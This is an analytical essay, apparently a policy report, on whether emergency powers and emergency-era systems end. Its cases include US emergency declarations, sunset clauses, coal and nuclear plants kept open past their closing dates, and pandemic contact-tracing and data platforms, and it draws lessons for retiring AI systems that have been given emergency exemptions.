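Emergencies declared over domestic disasters are a better comparison, and they have tended to end. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, President Bush suspended a wage rule for federal construction work and restored it eight weeks later. President Obama's swine flu emergency lapsed after a year, and the Covid-19 emergency lasted three years. The exception is the emergency that Bush declared three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which gives the president extra powers over the armed forces and was still in force almost 25 years later.

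A long emergency can also preserve the government's power to remove software it considers dangerous. In 2019 Trump declared an emergency over foreign threats to information technology, and in 2020 he used it to order bans on the Chinese apps TikTok and WeChat. Courts blocked the bans, and Biden withdrew the orders in 2021. But in 2024 the Commerce Department used its authority under the same emergency to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling or updating its antivirus software in the United States. The government would have lost that authority if the president had let the emergency lapse.

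### Countries where parliament must vote

Requiring the legislature to approve each renewal, the obvious repair to the American system, may not be enough to end an emergency. Israel's provisional legislature declared an emergency in May 1948, days after independence, and the country has been under one ever since. Under a Basic Law that took effect in 1996, a declaration can last no more than a year, so the Knesset has to keep renewing it.

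Israel's state of emergency has continued partly because a number of ordinary statutes, including one on the control of goods and services, operate only during an emergency. In 1999 the Association for Civil Rights in Israel asked the Supreme Court to end the emergency. The court dismissed the petition in 2012, noting that the government had begun to separate these laws from the emergency. The US Congress had faced the same problem in 1976 and resolved it more quickly.

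South Africa's 1996 constitution is much stricter. An emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, and each extension can last at most three months. The first extension needs a majority of all members, and later ones need 60%. Courts can rule on whether the declaration was valid.

When Covid-19 arrived, the government declared a "national state of disaster" instead of using this procedure. A 2002 statute lets a minister extend that status one month at a time without a parliamentary vote, and it stayed in place from March 2020 to April 2022. The strict rule may have kept the government from suspending constitutional rights, which only a formal emergency allows, but it did not limit how long the government used exceptional powers. A strict limit on one kind of emergency exemption for AI could fail in the same way if officials could use a looser exemption instead.

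Spain did use its formal procedure, which requires a vote after fifteen days. Its first Covid-19 state of alarm began on 14 March 2020, and the lower house extended it six times. In late March, 321 of the 350 deputies voted for an extension, but in June only 177 did. The government let the state of alarm end on 21 June. Ministers had to win a majority every two weeks, and the votes showed their support falling.

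### What comparisons across many countries add

About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions, according to the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt. In *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (2018), they built an index of how much these provisions favour the executive. Its criteria include who may declare an emergency, who must approve it, and what the government may then do.

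Their *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022) used this approach to ask whether emergency powers help in natural disasters. After controlling for disaster severity, they found that more people died where the constitution gave the executive greater advantages. This surprised them, and they thought the most likely explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their own power.

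That finding is a reason to doubt that more executive power saves lives, but it does not prove that the power caused the deaths. Countries with a dominant president may also have weak building rules or poor hospitals, which could explain the deaths. The finding also concerns deaths, while the main question here is whether the powers ended.

Research on Covid-19 has a similar gap. Bjørnskov and Voigt's *This Time Is Different?* (2022) and Lundgren, Klamberg and colleagues' *Emergency Powers in Response to COVID-19* (2020) both concentrate on governments' early responses to the pandemic. Lundgren and colleagues compared 180 countries from January to 12 June 2020 and found that governments were more likely to declare an emergency when many others in their region had done so. Weak democracies poorly prepared for a pandemic were also considerably more likely to declare an emergency than dictatorships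 or well-prepared, robust democracies.

If imitation and poor preparation also influence decisions about AI, a country might keep a risky system running partly because its neighbours do. The study covers events only up to June 2020, so it cannot show which emergency powers lasted.

### Do sunset clauses end powers?

Counter-terrorism laws are a hard test for sunset clauses. Legislators often pass these laws within weeks of an attack and include an expiry date to reassure critics. When that date approaches, they have to decide whether to give up a power that might prevent another attack.

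The best-known American example is the USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and repeatedly renewed the other two, along with a related power from 2004. One of those two provisions let investigators demand business records, and the National Security Agency (NSA) used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Edward Snowden revealed this in 2013. The powers were next due to expire in 2015, which forced Congress to act, and it ended the bulk collection. All three temporary powers lapsed in March 2020, when the House and Senate failed to agree on another renewal.

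Britain passed a "temporary" Prevention of Terrorism Act eight days after the Birmingham pub bombings of November 1974. Parliament renewed and re-enacted it for 25 years, then replaced it with a permanent law in 2000. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and extended it six times. It ended in November 2017, just after parliament had put versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law. The new provisions also had an expiry date, but parliament made them permanent in 2021.

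Some emergency powers did expire. In 2006 Britain raised the limit on holding terrorism suspects without charge from 14 days to 28, subject to annual renewal. A new coalition government let the longer limit lapse in January 2011. Police had not held anyone beyond 14 days since 2007, so losing it made little difference to them. In Canada, the House of Commons voted in 2007 against renewing powers of preventive arrest and compulsory questioning, but parliament brought them back in 2013.

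These are well-known cases from four countries, so they can't show how often emergency powers are renewed. Each power that lapsed had an expiry date, so its supporters had to win a vote to keep it, and they no longer could or no longer wanted to. Britain had a new government, Canada had a minority government, and in the United States the two chambers disagreed.

Even when a sunset clause works, a government may find another legal basis for the same activity. The main US law on export controls had an expiry date, and Congress repeatedly let it lapse. Nixon and Ford then used emergency powers to keep the controls in place, and later presidents did the same. Six of the 91 declarations on the Brennan Center's list are titled "Continuation of Export Control Regulations". The latest, from August 2001, was still in force in June 2026, although Congress had passed a new export-control law in 2018.

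### Three theories of why powers last

Higgs described the ratchet effect in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of American government. He argued that government retreats after a crisis, but not to where it would have been without one. One reason is that people come to see the new powers as normal.

Security laws fit this pattern well. Most of the temporary PATRIOT Act provisions became permanent, and the British and French emergency laws ended only once permanent replacements existed. The Trading with the Enemy Act fits even better. Congress passed it for the First World War, extended it to peacetime emergencies in 1933 after 38 minutes of debate in the House, and confined it to wartime again only in 1977.

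But disaster emergencies mostly ended, and so did most of the sanctions emergencies of the 1990s. Higgs's comparison with a world without the crisis is also hard to test. For example, Congress might have expanded surveillance after 2001 anyway as communications moved online. The record therefore supports a ratchet in security powers, but not a rule that every emergency leaves government permanently larger.

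Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *The Executive Unbound* (2010) that law barely restrains a modern executive, especially in a crisis, because legislatures and courts are too slow and know too little. In their view, elections and public opinion restrain it instead. The record of emergencies supports their argument. Presidents have ended almost all of them, the first border emergency ended only after a change of president, and courts often refuse to review a declaration because they consider it a political question.

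The courts have been more willing to limit what a president does with an emergency. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, and it had earlier struck down Biden's use of the Covid-19 emergency to cancel more than $400 billion in student loans. Diamond also describes a ruling that blocked a National Guard deployment in Oregon, and five that stopped the administration from halting construction of offshore wind farms. Posner and Vermeule could fairly reply that most of these rulings came in calmer times and that judges might defer more in a war, but the rulings still forced the government to change what it was doing.

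The tariff ruling did not end the emergencies behind the tariffs, so U.S. law seems to limit how emergency powers are used better than how long they last. An AI developer objecting to an order to keep an unsafe system running might do better to argue that the statute does not allow the order than to deny that an emergency exists.

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), an article about terrorism, Bruce Ackerman proposed making emergencies harder to extend the longer they last. The executive could act alone for a week or two, and a majority of the legislature could then approve the emergency for about two months. Extending it would require 60% of the vote for the next two months, 70% for the two after that, and 80% for every later extension. At that last stage, 21 of the 100 US senators could end an emergency, whereas ending one at present can take 67.

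South Africa has the first two steps of this scheme in its constitution but did not use them for Covid-19. Spain's votes give a rough idea of how such steps might work. By late May 2020 the government had the votes of 177 deputies, short of the 210 it would have needed for a 60% majority. Ackerman's rule would have ended the state of alarm about three weeks early, though some deputies might have voted differently if their votes had been decisive.

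Ackerman's rule could let a determined minority end the permission for an ambulance scheduler while patients still depended on it. A minority's power to end permissions is the rule's greatest strength, but for a critical AI system it is also the main danger. Like an automatic end date, the rule would need a working fallback.

### When the power and the machine part ways

All three theories are about legal powers, and a power can outlast the system it authorises. After Congress ended bulk collection in 2015, phone companies kept the records and the NSA requested the ones it wanted. In 2018 the agency deleted three years of these records because companies had sent it some it had no right to hold. It stopped the programme in early 2019. The administration nevertheless asked Congress that August to make the legal power permanent, and the power did not lapse until March 2020, about a year after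 the programme stopped.

A government can also end an emergency on time while equipment it bought under emergency rules keeps running under ordinary law. This can't be seen from the dates of declarations and renewals. Power stations are better evidence, because many have a planned closing date and whether they generate electricity after it is easy to check.

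## Power plants kept open by emergencies

Governments in the United States, Germany, Ukraine and Armenia have kept power plants running past their planned closing dates, or reopened closed ones, because they feared electricity shortages. Germany's last three reactors closed three and a half months late. Chernobyl's last reactor ran seven years past a closing date that Ukraine's parliament had set. Armenia reopened a reactor more than six years after it closed and plans to run it into the 2030s. The American plants, most of which burn coal, are still under emergency orders.

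### A power meant for short crises

The American orders rest on section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which dates from 1935. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) describes it as a power to require almost any temporary change in how the electricity system operates. The energy secretary can use it in wartime, or after deciding that an emergency exists because of a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, power plants or fuel, or "other causes". The secretary doesn't need a national emergency declaration, so the power doesn't depend on the annual renewals that keep those declarations in force.

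Congress added a time limit in 2015. An order that may conflict with environmental rules can last no more than 90 days, and the plant may break those rules only during the hours necessary to meet the emergency. However, the energy secretary, who issues these orders, can renew them for another 90 days as often as he thinks necessary.

The department's 1981 regulations treat the power as short-term help. A utility may rely on it during an unexpected shortage but "must solve long-term problems itself". For most of the power's history, officials used it that way. The Congressional Research Service counted 39 events that led to orders between 2000 and 1 October 2026, and 23 of them were storms, heat waves or other bad weather. The shortest order, during a Texas heat wave in 2023, covered four hours on each of two days.

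The longest completed case lasted from June 2017 to March 2019. Two coal units in Virginia stayed available, in breach of mercury limits, while builders finished a transmission project. The department renewed its permission for this many times, but it was clear that the permission would end once the project was finished.

### Campbell and the six plants that followed

The J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close on 31 May 2025, and its owner, Consumers Energy, had spent four years preparing. Michigan Public's *Feds' order to halt closure of aging Michigan coal plant is illegal* (2026) reports that the state and the regional grid operator, the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), had both approved the closure, and that the company had identified a gas plant to replace the electricity. On 23 May, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered that the plant remain available.

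A week later he issued a similar order for two units at Eddystone in Pennsylvania that burn gas or oil. The Department of Energy's *2025 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2025) lists the first renewals for both plants. By the end of the year he had also issued orders for coal plants in Washington state and Colorado and two in Indiana, and in June 2026 he issued one for a coal plant in Florida.

That makes seven plants in six states. The Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) shows 23 orders delaying their retirement between January and the end of November 2026. Ten more from 2025 bring the total to 33. The total excludes several orders for Wagner, a Maryland plant that needed permission to exceed its pollution limits and whose grid operator had asked for help.

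Emergency orders since 2000 had normally followed an application from a grid operator or utility. The Congressional Research Service found no sign that operators had asked for any of these seven, which is one of the main differences between them and earlier orders. Neither of the operators responsible for Campbell and Eddystone had identified a reliability risk from closing the plants. Klass and Owen's *The President and the Power Grid* (2026) calls the first Campbell order unprecedented in several ways, one being that state and federal regulators had already decided the plant was not needed.

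The department also extended its intervention in all seven of these cases, but in only 12 of the other 32 events on the Congressional Research Service's list.

### Is there an emergency?

The department has a serious argument about the grid as a whole. In its *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026), it defended its finding that parts of the Midwest were short of both electricity and power plants. It relied on an "elevated" risk rating for the region from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which monitors the grid's reliability.

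In a longer-term forecast from July 2025, the department also projected that American demand would grow by 101 gigawatts by 2030, about half of it from data centres. If many old plants retired and few new ones replaced them, customers could go short of power for 817 hours a year, or about 34 days, compared with 8.1 hours now. Under more generous assumptions about supply, the figure was about 270 hours. The department cautioned that grid operators would not let this happen in practice. The hours measure how much new demand, including from AI, the grid could not serve under those assumptions, so they are a poor guide to the blackouts people should expect.

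Government lawyers also told the appeals court in May 2026 that a retired coal plant is hard to restart, so the secretary should not have to wait for a blackout before acting, Inside Climate News reported. This argument for preserving an option deserves some weight. Thirteen states, led by West Virginia, have supported the department in court. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling* quotes their complaint that judges had limited its powers "at a hard moment for the grid". PJM, Eddystone's grid operator, had not requested the order for that plant but issued a supportive statement afterward.

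Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and several environmental groups challenged the Campbell order, saying that no shortage was imminent and that Michigan had already arranged replacement supplies. Later evidence supports them on the immediate need. NERC lowered the region's risk to "normal" for summer 2026, and The Regulatory Review's *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* (2026) points out that this assessment did not count Campbell among the expected supplies, so the region looked safe without it. The department's later orders rely less on the coming summer and more on a shortage that it expects to last for years. That forecast may prove correct, but the 1981 regulations left such long-term problems to utilities.

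Prolonging the orders could even make the long-term shortage worse. Olson, Sercy and Norris's *Niskanen Center files amicus brief in federal suit over DOE's intervention* describes a court brief, joined by the economists Paul Joskow and Richard Schmalensee, which argues that the Campbell order undermines electricity markets. One plausible mechanism is that investors who expect the government to hold old plants open whenever supply looks tight have less reason to build new ones, which makes the next closure harder.

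### Who pays

Closing Campbell was supposed to save customers nearly $600 million by 2040. Instead, Consumers Energy reported $295 million in costs from May 2025 to the end of June 2026, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *AG Nessel to Challenge 6th Unlawful DOE Order Forcing Operation* (2026). Walton (2026) reported in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* that the company had spent more than $300 million by November.

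The extra cost may be much lower. The company's lawyer put the net cost at $43 million in court in May, according to Canary Media. "Net" presumably means after subtracting what the plant earned from selling electricity, though that alone may not explain such a large gap. The Sierra Club, which opposes the orders, estimates that plants in all six states have cost customers more than $600 million, over half of it at Campbell.

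Consumers Energy wants to recover its costs from customers across the northern and central parts of MISO's territory, which extends well beyond Michigan. In March 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved a way to share the costs of Culley, one of the Indiana plants, according to its *Summaries March 2026 Commission Meeting* (2026). So the department decides, the owner expects reimbursement, and households that had no part in the decision each pay a little. None of them has a strong financial reason to push for the arrangement to end. A vendor guaranteed payment for an AI system under a government order would also lack a strong financial reason to seek an end to the order.

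### The courts

On 11 September 2026, three judges of the federal appeals court in Washington unanimously struck down the first Campbell order (Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle, 2026, *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running*). Under the court's test, as summarised in the Climate Litigation Database's *People of the State of Michigan v. U.S. Department of Energy*, there must be a risk of substantial harm from inadequate supply, and that risk must call for immediate action by the department rather than the states. "The mere possibility of an electricity supply shortfall" was not enough when the department could not specify how severe the shortfall might be, how likely it was, or when and where it would happen.

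The judges also worried about how the department's reading would affect everyone else's planning. Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Loses First Court Case Challenging DOE Orders for Coal Plants* (2026), a statement from lawyers on the winning side, quotes the judges' warning that this reading "invites frequent federal interventions" that threaten the stability of the energy market.

Yet Campbell did not close. The order the judges struck down had expired in August 2025, almost 13 months before the ruling, and the department had since issued five more for the same plant. On the day of the ruling, it renewed the order for the plant in Washington state. By the end of November, it had renewed the orders for the other six.

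The department issued its seventh order for Campbell on 13 November, while it was asking the full court to rehear the case. The Associated Press described this as defiance (Daly, 2026, *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay*). The department said it disagreed with the ruling and the plant was necessary to prevent blackouts. The court denied the rehearing request in early December (Howland, 2026, *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision*). The case could still go to the Supreme Court. The orders for the seven plants expire between 11 December 2026 and 28 February 2027 unless the department renews them again.

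Here the 90-day limit, which should make an emergency power safer, helped the department avoid timely court review. Each order expired long before a judge could rule on it, and the order that replaced it was formally a new decision. Court review of one order at a time was therefore too slow to close a plant that the government was determined to keep open. By August 2026, Michigan's attorney general had filed five requests for rehearing with the department and four court petitions.

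### Germany's last reactors

After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Germany's parliament set 31 December 2022 as the closing date for the country's last reactors. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and then cut its gas deliveries to Germany. The three remaining plants, Isar 2, Emsland and Neckarwestheim 2, were supplying about 6% of German electricity.

Within the governing coalition, the Free Democrats wanted to run the reactors for longer, while the Green economy minister proposed keeping only the two southern ones in reserve. Chancellor Olaf Scholz settled the dispute on 17 October, using his authority over his ministers to let all three reactors run until 15 April 2023 at the latest.

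Scholz could bind his cabinet but not change the statutory date, so parliament amended the Atomic Energy Act in November. The amendment set the new date and allowed the operators to use only the fuel they already had. Meanwhile, the government brought coal plants back into the market and built a terminal for imported liquefied natural gas, which opened in December. The winter was mild, and gas stores stayed fairly full.

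In April, the Free Democrats asked for the reactors to remain on standby, and Bavaria's premier proposed running Isar 2 under state control. The reactors closed on 15 April anyway. A longer extension would have required new fuel, another act of parliament and probably a thorough safety review, since the operators had skipped the one due in 2019 on the grounds that the plants would soon close.

### Chernobyl's other reactors

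The explosion in April 1986 destroyed one of Chernobyl's four reactors. The Soviet authorities had the other three running again by the end of 1987. A fire in October 1991 permanently disabled one of them, and Ukraine's parliament decided to close the last two by the end of 1993. But the newly independent country could not pay for all the fuel it imported from Russia, and in October 1993 parliament reversed its decision.

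Ukraine finally kept to a closure date that it had negotiated with the G7 countries and the European Commission. In a memorandum signed on 20 December 1995, Ukraine agreed to close Chernobyl by 2000, and the other parties agreed to help finance energy projects and the costs of closure. One reactor stopped in November 1996 and the last on 15 December 2000.

Ukraine wanted two new reactors, at Khmelnytskyi and Rivne, to replace Chernobyl's output, but neither was ready until 2004. The country managed without them largely because its economy had shrunk so much in the 1990s. In 1997, an expert panel for the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development had concluded that Ukraine already had more generating capacity than it needed. Parliament had thought Chernobyl indispensable in 1993. Within a few years the plant had become replaceable, but it took foreign pressure and money to close it.

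### Metsamor

Armenia shows what can happen when a government closes a critical plant and then loses the energy supplies meant to replace it. The earthquake of 7 December 1988 killed at least 25,000 people but did not damage the two reactors at Metsamor, near the capital, Yerevan. The Soviet government closed them early in 1989 because a later earthquake might damage them. The precaution was reasonable at the time because Armenia could draw on the rest of the Soviet grid and on fuel from its neighbours.

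Within three years the Soviet Union had dissolved and Armenia was involved in a war with Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh. Azerbaijan and Turkey blockaded Armenia, and saboteurs repeatedly blew up the gas pipeline through Georgia. In the worst winters many households had electricity for only an hour or two a day. The government decided in 1993 to reopen the plant. The newer reactor restarted with Russian help in November 1995, but the older one stayed shut.

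The reactor soon supplied around 40% of Armenia's electricity. The European Union pressed for closure by 2004 and offered €100 million towards it, but the Armenian government said that replacing the plant would cost several times as much. The government later modernised the reactor to run until 2026, then planned a further extension to 2036. The earthquake risk remained, but Armenians had already experienced life without the plant.

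Metsamor is also a partial counterexample to the American argument that closure is irreversible. Armenia restarted a reactor that had been closed for more than six years, but this took over two years from the decision. A mothballed plant can be a useful long-term reserve, though it can't be restarted in time for the next winter.

### Why Germany's delay was short

| Case | Who decided, and how | Substitute supply | New end date | Result |
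|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, seven plants | Energy secretary, by renewable 90-day orders | Already arranged for Campbell | None beyond each order | All under orders in early December 2026 |
| Germany, three reactors | Chancellor, then parliament by statute | Revived coal plants, imported gas | 15 April 2023 | Closed on that date |
| Ukraine, Chernobyl | Parliament in 1993, then an international agreement | Spare capacity as demand fell | By 2000 | Closed 15 December 2000 |
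| Armenia, Metsamor | Soviet government closed it, Armenian government reopened it | Very little during the blockade | None that held | One reactor reopened, with plans to run to 2036 |

A lack of substitutes explains the Armenian case well and the Ukrainian case in part, but it does not explain Campbell. Metsamor reopened because people in Armenia could not live without its power, so better fallbacks would have helped there. Campbell, in Michigan, already had an approved replacement. Under the earlier cost model, such a replacement can do nearly all of a plant's work, so closing Campbell should have caused little disruption, but a legal order kept it open.

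Germany differed from the United States most clearly in how hard it was to extend the emergency measures. German ministers could not extend the reactors' lives again without going back to parliament, and the reactors were running out of fuel. The American orders also lapse unless they are renewed, but one official can renew them with a signature, without needing a new law or reactor fuel.

The politics differed too. Germany's government included a party founded partly to close the reactors, and the utilities had long planned for the closures. In Washington, the administration wanted to revive coal. Either difference could have produced the same results under other rules, and four cases are too few to separate the effects of politics from those of the rules. A harsh winter might also have persuaded Germany to keep its reactors open longer. Ukraine's parliament set a firm closing date and then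 abandoned it, so giving parliament control of the date makes an extension harder but still possible.

The Virginia coal units of 2017–19 are a useful comparison with Campbell because they ran under the same American law. Their extension lasted much longer than Germany's, but it ended once the transmission project was ready. A regulator who lets an AI system run past its closing date could similarly name what the fallback still lacks, such as 20 retrained dispatchers, and make somebody responsible for providing it. If the permission ends when the dispatchers are ready, the regulator does not have to guess how long the crisis will last. The permission would still need a final end date, because the operator might delay the training.

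### Where the comparison with AI fails

Engineers know how much a power plant produces, and a grid operator can calculate what would happen if it were unavailable on the hottest day of the year. Campbell's closure went through that kind of study. There is no comparable measure of what an AI scheduler adds to an ambulance service, and few operators measure how their staff would perform without it. A government's claim that an AI system was indispensable would be harder to refute than the Department of Energy's claims, because the department's opponents could point to NERC's published assessment.

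The hazards of a power plant are also easier to measure than those of an AI system. Regulators can meter a coal plant's emissions, and engineers have decades of experience with a reactor design. Any estimate of an AI system's chance of serious failure may be guesswork, and that chance can change when the vendor updates the model. An exemption for an AI service could therefore end up covering a model that nobody had tested when the regulator granted it, while an exemption for Campbell covers the same boilers at each renewal.

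In some ways, an AI system is easier to stop than a power plant. An operator can store a model's weights at almost no cost and load them again later, provided it still has the computers and staff to run the model. The government's argument that a coal plant is difficult to restart is therefore much weaker for AI. A replacement model may also be available within days, while a power plant takes years to build.

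A stop order may not reach every copy of an AI model, however. A city that shuts down an AI system can find the same model still running in its hospital's or contractor's software, whereas Germany had no second Isar 2 running elsewhere when it closed the reactor. The German reactors' limited fuel also set a physical deadline that helped to close them. Software doesn't run out of fuel, so a regulator would have to set a deadline by rule.

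Electricity is also more interchangeable than the work of AI systems. A hospital can use power from any plant on the grid, so a substitute plant only has to be connected. Replacing an AI system can mean changing forms, data formats, staffing and habits, even if the new model is available within a day. In this respect, software that governments built in a hurry and later tried to retire is a closer comparison than any power plant.

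## Pandemic software: which systems were retired and which stayed

Governments and hospitals quickly adopted a lot of software in 2020. Australia and Singapore later shut down their contact-tracing apps and deleted the data. In England, an emergency data store that ran on software from the American company Palantir led to a much larger platform, which ministers decided in November 2026 to keep until 2029. A hospital in Michigan switched off a predictive alert in April 2020 because the pandemic had made it unreliable. Most of these systems involved little or no AI, so they are better evidence about suppliers, data and working habits than about AI.

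### COVIDSafe and its written ending

Australia released its COVIDSafe app in April 2020. The app used Bluetooth to record which phones had been close to each other, and users who tested positive could upload their record to a national data store for contact tracers. In May, parliament added rules for the app to the Privacy Act that made it a crime to force anyone to install it or to use its data for almost anything except contact tracing.

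The same rules set out how the app would be shut down. According to OAIC's *Privacy obligations regarding COVIDSafe and COVID app data*, a notice from the national privacy regulator, the health minister had to make a formal determination once satisfied that the app was no longer required or no longer likely to be effective. The government then had to stop collecting data, withdraw the app and delete the data it held. The Australian Government (2022) registered the determination on 9 August, and it took effect a week later.

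The regulator, OAIC, also checked that this had happened. Its *COVIDSafe assessment 5 obligations after the end of the COVIDSafe data period* found that the health department had switched off the upload connection and that the app had been absent from Apple's and Google's stores since 16 August. OAIC confirmed in a separate statement that the department had deleted all the data.

The decommissioning was orderly but slow. The law set no date for it, and Information Age's *Government kills failed $21m COVIDSafe app* reported that the data store had received nothing new since May 2021. Keeping the system running cost about A$75,000 a month, according to The Independent's *‘Please uninstall’: Australia’s multi-million dollar Covid app branded ‘failure’ and decommissioned*, which comes to roughly A$1.1 million over the 15 months without new data. The app was shut down within three months of a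 change of government. The new health minister, Mark Butler, had no reason to defend it and called it "a colossal waste".

Public Spectrum reported that nearly 8 million people registered but only about 800 agreed to upload their data. That comparison exaggerates the failure, because only people who tested positive needed to upload. Butler's other figures are better evidence of it. In more than two years, the app had found two infections and 17 close contacts that human tracers had missed.

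### TraceTogether and the police

Singapore released TraceTogether, which also used Bluetooth, in March 2020. A companion system called SafeEntry recorded visits to shops, offices and other places. At its peak, more than 90% of residents used TraceTogether, largely because they needed it to enter many public places.

Ministers had said that the data was only for contact tracing. In January 2021, the government told parliament that the police could also demand it under ordinary criminal procedure law, and had already done so in a murder case. After a public outcry, parliament changed the law in February so that investigators and courts could use the data only for serious crimes, as Ong (2023) recalled in *Opening remarks by Minister for Health Mr Ong Ye Kung*. In *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, Tan (2021) answered members who asked what would happen if prosecutors later reduced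 a serious charge to a minor one.

The original promise failed because it could not legally override an older, more general police power. Even the new law permitted something that ministers had ruled out. A government that promises to use an AI system only during an emergency could face the same problem if other laws already allow wider use.

The 2021 law also let the minister name a date after which the systems were no longer needed, and officials then had to delete the data, according to MustShareNews' *TraceTogether & SafeEntry Discontinued & Data Deleted, Tokens Can Be Recycled*. Singapore shut the systems down in stages. It stopped collecting contact records from infected people in April 2022 and stopped requiring check-ins that October. In February 2023 it began taking back the small devices it had given to people without smartphones, which it planned to refurbish and recycle, according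 to MDDI's *Further Step Down of TraceTogether Programme as Singapore Exits Acute Phase* (2023). But it kept users' registration details so that it could restart both systems quickly if a dangerous variant appeared, ZDNET's *Singapore removes personal data collected for COVID-19 contact tracing* reported.

A year later, ministers judged that risk low and ended both systems for good. By 1 February 2024, officials had deleted all the data except the records from the murder case, according to MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024). The police will keep those records indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction.

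Singapore therefore suspended its system first and decommissioned it only when it was clearer that the system would not be needed again. The drawback was that Singapore held personal data for an extra year.

### Phone tracing by Israel's security service

In March 2020 Israel's government issued emergency regulations that let the Shin Bet, the country's internal security service, identify people who had been near an infected person. The Shin Bet used an existing system that collected phone location data for counter-terrorism, so it did not need an app, and nobody could opt out.

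A parliamentary committee refused to let the police keep using phone locations to enforce quarantine. A few days later, on 26 April, the Supreme Court ruled that the Shin Bet's tracing could not continue for long unless the government began legislating for it. The tracing stopped in June, when infections were low and the head of the Shin Bet opposed a law. Infections then rose, and in July the Knesset passed a temporary law that allowed the tracing but required the government to renew it every few weeks.

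In March 2021 the court restricted the Shin Bet's tracing to infected people who would not cooperate with human contact tracers. By then Israel had vaccinated much of its population, and the state comptroller had reported that about 3.5% of the people the Shin Bet identified were infected, compared with about 24% of those human investigators identified. It is therefore hard to tell how much the ruling mattered compared with the falling need for the tracing.

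When the Omicron variant appeared in November 2021, the government used new emergency regulations to restart the tracing within days, then let it lapse in less than a week. The court and parliament had limited one use of the system, but the system remained because the Shin Bet needed it for other work. Similarly, a ministry might stop using a general-purpose AI model for one task during a crisis but keep the accounts, connections and trained staff that would let it resume the next day.

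### From an emergency contract to a national platform

In March 2020 NHS England, which oversees England's health service, began combining data on beds, ventilators, tests and staff absences in a Covid-19 Data Store. Palantir supplied its Foundry software, at first for £1. A two-year deal worth £23.5 million followed in December, according to City A.M.'s *NHS hits back in legal row over £23m data deal with Palantir*.

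The news site openDemocracy sued over the extension of Palantir's NHS data contract because it feared "mission creep well beyond the pandemic". It told ITPro that the work also covered subjects such as Brexit (*Gov 'forced into major U-turn' on NHS deal with Palantir*). The site claimed victory because the government had promised not to extend the contract beyond Covid without consulting the public (*We’ve won our lawsuit over UK govt's £23m NHS data deal*, Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). An NHS spokesperson told ITPro that the campaigners had dropped a claim they could not win.

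Palantir kept its role and earned about £36 million more while the NHS was still choosing a supplier for a longer-term platform. HSJ's *NHSE pays £11.5m to extend Palantir data contract* reported that NHS England extended the existing contract for £11.5 million when that purchase ran late. In June 2023, NHS England agreed to pay a further £24.9 million to prepare the existing work for a move to the new platform.

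A consortium led by Palantir won that competition in November 2023. *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026), a briefing for MPs, describes the platform as a layer above hospitals' existing records that helps staff schedule operations, manage waiting lists and plan services. NHS England announced that the contract was worth £330 million over seven years. According to *UK government eyes early exit from Palantir contract* (2026), the official award notice gave £182.2 million up to February 2027, presumably because the notice covered only the first term. NHS England's *Contract explainer* dates that term from March 2024 to March 2027, with optional extensions of two years, one year and one year.

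NHS England argues that the platform is useful and that another supplier could replace it. Hospitals' own systems still hold the main patient record, users can export data at any time, and the contract sets terms for moving to another supplier. The NHS owns the shared data model and the tools its staff have built, and can take control of the service in an extreme event. But Palantir keeps the rights to Foundry, so a new supplier would probably have to rebuild tools that depend on it.

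NHS England and Palantir both say the platform is already improving how NHS services run, according to Powell. Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir in Britain, warned that ending the contract early would "harm patient care", according to Digital Health's *Government considers use of break clause in Palantir NHS contract* (2026).

Critics dispute these benefits. Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026), from a group that campaigns against the contract, reports that 29 NHS trusts counted as benefiting had not used the system. It adds that the statistics regulator had described as misleading a figure that ministers repeated. Hegarty's *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract* (2026), written for the campaign group Foxglove, reports that NHS England has admitted it can't show "cause and effect". MPs have worried more about dependence. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's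 *Rewiring the state* (2026) found the government "worryingly comfortable" with relying on a few large suppliers, including Palantir.

The complaints about low use and dependence partly conflict. A trust that has never used the platform could do without it, so poor uptake is evidence against lock-in as well as against the claimed benefits. Both complaints could be right about different hospitals. Settling this would require measuring how well the heaviest users could schedule operations without the platform.

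### Why ministers did not leave in 2027

The government could have let the contract end in March 2027 if NHS England told Palantir by December 2026. But a review found that changing supplier within four months would be too disruptive, according to Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026). On 16 November the health minister James Frith told MPs that the contract would run until March 2029. Stan (2026) reported in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* that a new tender will start in the second half of 2027 and take about 18 months.

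Four months was too little time to replace the supplier. At the pace Frith described, the tender would have had to begin by September 2025 for a new supplier to take over in March 2027. BNN Bloomberg's *UK reviewing Palantir’s NHS contract amid pressure to use break clause* (2026) reported in June 2026 that the government was still reviewing the contract, under pressure to leave it. By then ministers had the legal right to end the contract but had not prepared a replacement.

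Hegarty objects that they did not need one by March, because the contract requires Palantir to provide up to 24 months of support after termination. Hospitals could indeed have kept using the software until 2029 whether the contract was terminated or extended. But an extension gives them less reason to stop building new work on it than termination would have.

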